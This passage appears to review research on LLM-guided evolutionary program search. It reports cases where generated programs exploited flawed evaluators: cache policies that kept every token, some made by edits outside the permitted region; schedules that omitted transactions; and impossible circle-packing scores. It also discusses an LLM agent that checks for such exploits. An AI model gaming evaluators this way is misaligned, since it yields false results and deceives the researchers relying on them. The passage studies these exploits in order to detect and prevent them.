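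In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved policies for choosing which tokens to keep in the cache, using OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each policy was a short Python program that rated the tokens and returned a list of those to keep. Its score depended on how well a language model then did on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that test the use of long texts.

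The policies were supposed to discard 88 per cent of the language model's store, but in two of four runs the best policy scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with its full store. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, checked which tokens were kept, and saw that these policies had discarded none.

The original program selected tokens in two steps. It first reordered the list so that the k tokens with the highest ratings came last, then cut off everything before them. If four tokens have the ratings 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 and k is 2, the first step might give the order 3, 1, 4, 2, and the second step keeps tokens 4 and 2. The language model deleted the second step, which is only a few characters long, so the program returned the whole reordered list. The evaluator used the list without checking its length.

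Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator so that such a policy must return exactly the permitted number of different tokens. It now rejects a list of the wrong length as invalid, whatever its score would have been. They also put the missing step back into the two evolved policies and tested them again:

| Policy | RULER score with 88 per cent discarded |
|---|---|
| The policy that Poudel and colleagues recommend | 84.6 |
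| Best existing method in the comparison | 70.6 |
| First evolved policy, repaired | 68.2 |
| Second evolved policy, repaired | 27.0 |
| For comparison: nothing discarded | 95.7 |

Neutral drift may partly explain the low scores after the repair. Once a policy keeps every token, its ratings no longer affect its score, so selection cannot improve them or remove harmful changes to them.

The same deletion appeared in a longer run. The code that selected tokens lay outside the part of the program marked as editable, but OpenEvolve did not tell the language model about the markers or reject edits outside them. After 1,073 rounds the best policy had a genuine score of about 90.7. By round 1,264 a policy that kept every token had replaced it as the best, with a score of about 95.6, and Poudel and colleagues had to use the earlier program for their result. They propose that the system discard any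 edit outside the marked part.

The missing length check was easy to describe once somebody had seen the result, as were the incomplete tests that GenProg's patches passed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program, has also produced solutions that scored well without doing what its makers wanted.

### How one false score fills a population

A single false score can do lasting damage because it affects which programs become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues used settings from OpenEvolve with five separate subpopulations, or islands, of at most five programs each. The system picks a parent from the top fifth of an island 70 per cent of the time and from the rest 30 per cent of the time. In a full island, the top fifth is one program. If that program has a false score higher than any program can legitimately achieve, it will be the parent of about 70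 per cent of the island's new candidates for as long as it stays there.

When a program exploits a loophole, the offspring that keep it also score highly and displace programs that don't use it. After every 50 new candidates, the system copies the best programs to neighbouring islands. In systems of this kind, a loophole can also spread in a way that ordinary mutation doesn't allow. OpenEvolve's prompts include the three highest-scoring programs as examples, so the language model can copy a loophole into the descendants of a program that lacked it.

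Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) came across a flaw in an evaluator while comparing three evolutionary methods on five tasks in *Evolution or Illusion?*. One task was to put 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, into an order that finishes quickly. The score was 1,000,000 divided by one more than the total time. The best complete schedule took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. Another program scheduled only one transaction from each batch, leaving out the other 297, so it took 46 units and scored 21,277. The evaluator checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones.

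Only two of the 40 runs with that method found this trick. A researcher who did a single run would have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, and one who did three a 15 per cent chance. Doing more runs and keeping the best result raises the chance of getting a good program, but also of getting one with a false score. When the same team later examined the worst run on this task, they found the exploit in all of the top 69 programs, and over a third of all candidates in the run had the same false score.

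### A second check

Ishibashi and colleagues tried to stop false scores from spreading by adding a second check after the evaluator. A separate language-model agent reads each new program and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags cannot become parents. The researchers tested this on the 26-circle problem, with two runs under each set of conditions and a budget of 40 million tokens. Coding agents, which can run and correct a program several times before submitting it, produced the variations in these runs.

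| Model writing the programs | Access to records of earlier attempts | Share flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the check, the stronger model's runs reported scores above 10 billion. In a real packing, the circles' total area is at most 1, so the sum of the 26 radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded all scores above 3 from the last column of the table.

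They write that the check improved the stronger model's results, but the best valid scores do not support this, since they are equal in the first row and lower with the check in the second. One reason may be that the check uses tokens. In the first row, the budget covered 338 candidates with the check and 452 without it. The false scores also seem to have done less harm than the theory predicts, since runs that contained them still found a packing as good as any in the experiment.

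On this problem, a limit of 3 in the evaluator would have caught the absurd scores with almost no extra computation. A second reader is more useful when nobody knows the highest possible score, or when a false score is believable, such as 2.64. Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The table is consistent with this, but it covers only two models and one task. It also counts the programs that the checking agent flagged, which may include legitimate programs and leave out subtle exploits.

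Rerunning a program and measuring what the score leaves out is a more direct check. Counting the scheduled transactions, for example, requires no judgement about the code.

### Evolution against fresh attempts

Earlier sections used samples of random genomes to help show how much of a result came from selection. The equivalent for language models is to have the model write many programs, without showing it any earlier ones, and keep the best. This is a much stronger baseline than random bytes because the model was trained on so much human code.

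In their first paper, from September 2026, Oved and colleagues used such samples only as a baseline. They gave each of the three evolutionary methods 40 runs of 200 rounds on each task and measured the budget in candidate programs. The best method depended on the budget. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply to many places, EvoX had the worst average result after one run and the best after 40. Published comparisons often use one to three runs.

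The following month, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared the same runs with 8,000 independent samples per task. They argue that comparing the methods by number of candidates is unfair to sampling. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent and other programs, which grow during a run, so one evolved candidate uses between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. The tokens used for one evolved candidate are therefore enough for nearly six independent samples.

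The table shows the ratio of the best evolved score to the best sampled score, excluding exploits. The ranges cover the three evolutionary methods, and gpt-5-mini generated all the programs.

| Task | Equal number of candidates | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle between any three is large) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
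| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (distribute language-model requests over computers) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal cost, evolution was ahead by more than 5 per cent in only 3 of the 15 combinations of task and method, all on the Heilbronn problem. In the other 12, its lead was smaller or it had none.

Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of these systems is often an "accounting artifact", but their figures support a weaker claim. Switching from candidates to tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, and 11 of the 15 combinations were within 5 per cent even before the switch. The largest correction came from removing the incomplete schedules, which reduced one ratio from 5.06 to about 1.03.

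A lead of a few per cent can also separate an ordinary packing from a record. The best evolved packings in these experiments scored about 2.636, just above the best human result of 2.634. A 4 per cent lead implies that the best sampled packing scored about 2.53, far below both.

The comparison also stops at 28 to 48 million tokens per task, the amount used for sampling, because Oved and colleagues did not extrapolate beyond it. They therefore used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. The evolved scores were still rising at that point, while the last doubling of the number of samples had improved the sampled scores by 0 to 3.6 per cent, so larger budgets would probably favour evolution.

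The result also depends on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution was ahead by 17 to 26 per cent on Heilbronn and by 1 to 7 per cent on circle packing, much as before. Oved and colleagues tried gemini-2.5-flash on the other three tasks, and evolution was ahead by an average of 30 per cent. On Cloudcast, it was ahead by 53 to 59 per cent, whereas with gpt-5-mini it had barely been ahead.

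### When editing a good program pays

Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn result by a long path of improvement, on which it keeps paying to edit a good program. A simple calculation shows why the length of the path matters. Suppose a good solution needs several improvements, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in any attempt. An evolutionary search can keep one improvement while it looks for the next. A fresh sample needs all of them at once, but costs a sixth as much. Measured in the price of one sample, the average costs are:

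| Improvements needed | Evolutionary search | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 240 | 10,000 |

Sampling takes less computation than evolution when a solution needs one or two improvements, but evolution takes far less when it needs three or more. The logic function EQU in Avida was an extreme case of a solution needing many improvements, since it never evolved unless simpler functions were also rewarded. Language models reduce the number of improvements left to find because their first attempt may already contain several. This could be why evolution added more with one model than with another on the same task.

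Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) provide evidence in *DeltaEvolve* that selection helps within the evolutionary loop. They ran a system like AlphaEvolve on five tasks and varied how it chose earlier programs for its prompts. Choosing them at random instead of by score worsened results on all five tasks, and on one the score fell from 2.642 to 1.429. Results hardly changed when the system chose good programs but left their scores out of the prompts, so the language model apparently benefits from seeing good programs even without their scores. However, random old programs may be worse than none, so the experiment does not show that the loop would beat sampling new programs independently with the same amount of compute.

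More work on each candidate can also replace some of the generations. On the circle problem, Ishibashi and colleagues compared their coding agents with OpenEvolve, which has the model write each program in a single reply. With the same model and token budget of 40 million, the agents reached 2.636 with 452 candidates, while OpenEvolve reached 2.541 with 1,510. Each agent could test and correct its program before submitting it, so some of the improvement happened outside the evolutionary algorithm.

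The work that people do before a run can strongly affect what evolution produces. The cache policy that Poudel and colleagues recommend rates tokens by a weighted sum of three measurements. After earlier runs had stalled, the researchers changed which measurements the programs could use and started a new run from a policy that scored about 91.2 in the setting used for evolution. In 25 rounds, evolution changed the weights from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and the score rose by about 0.2. When the researchers started from an older policy that used other measurements, evolution never tried any of these three in five runs of 500 rounds each, although all were available.
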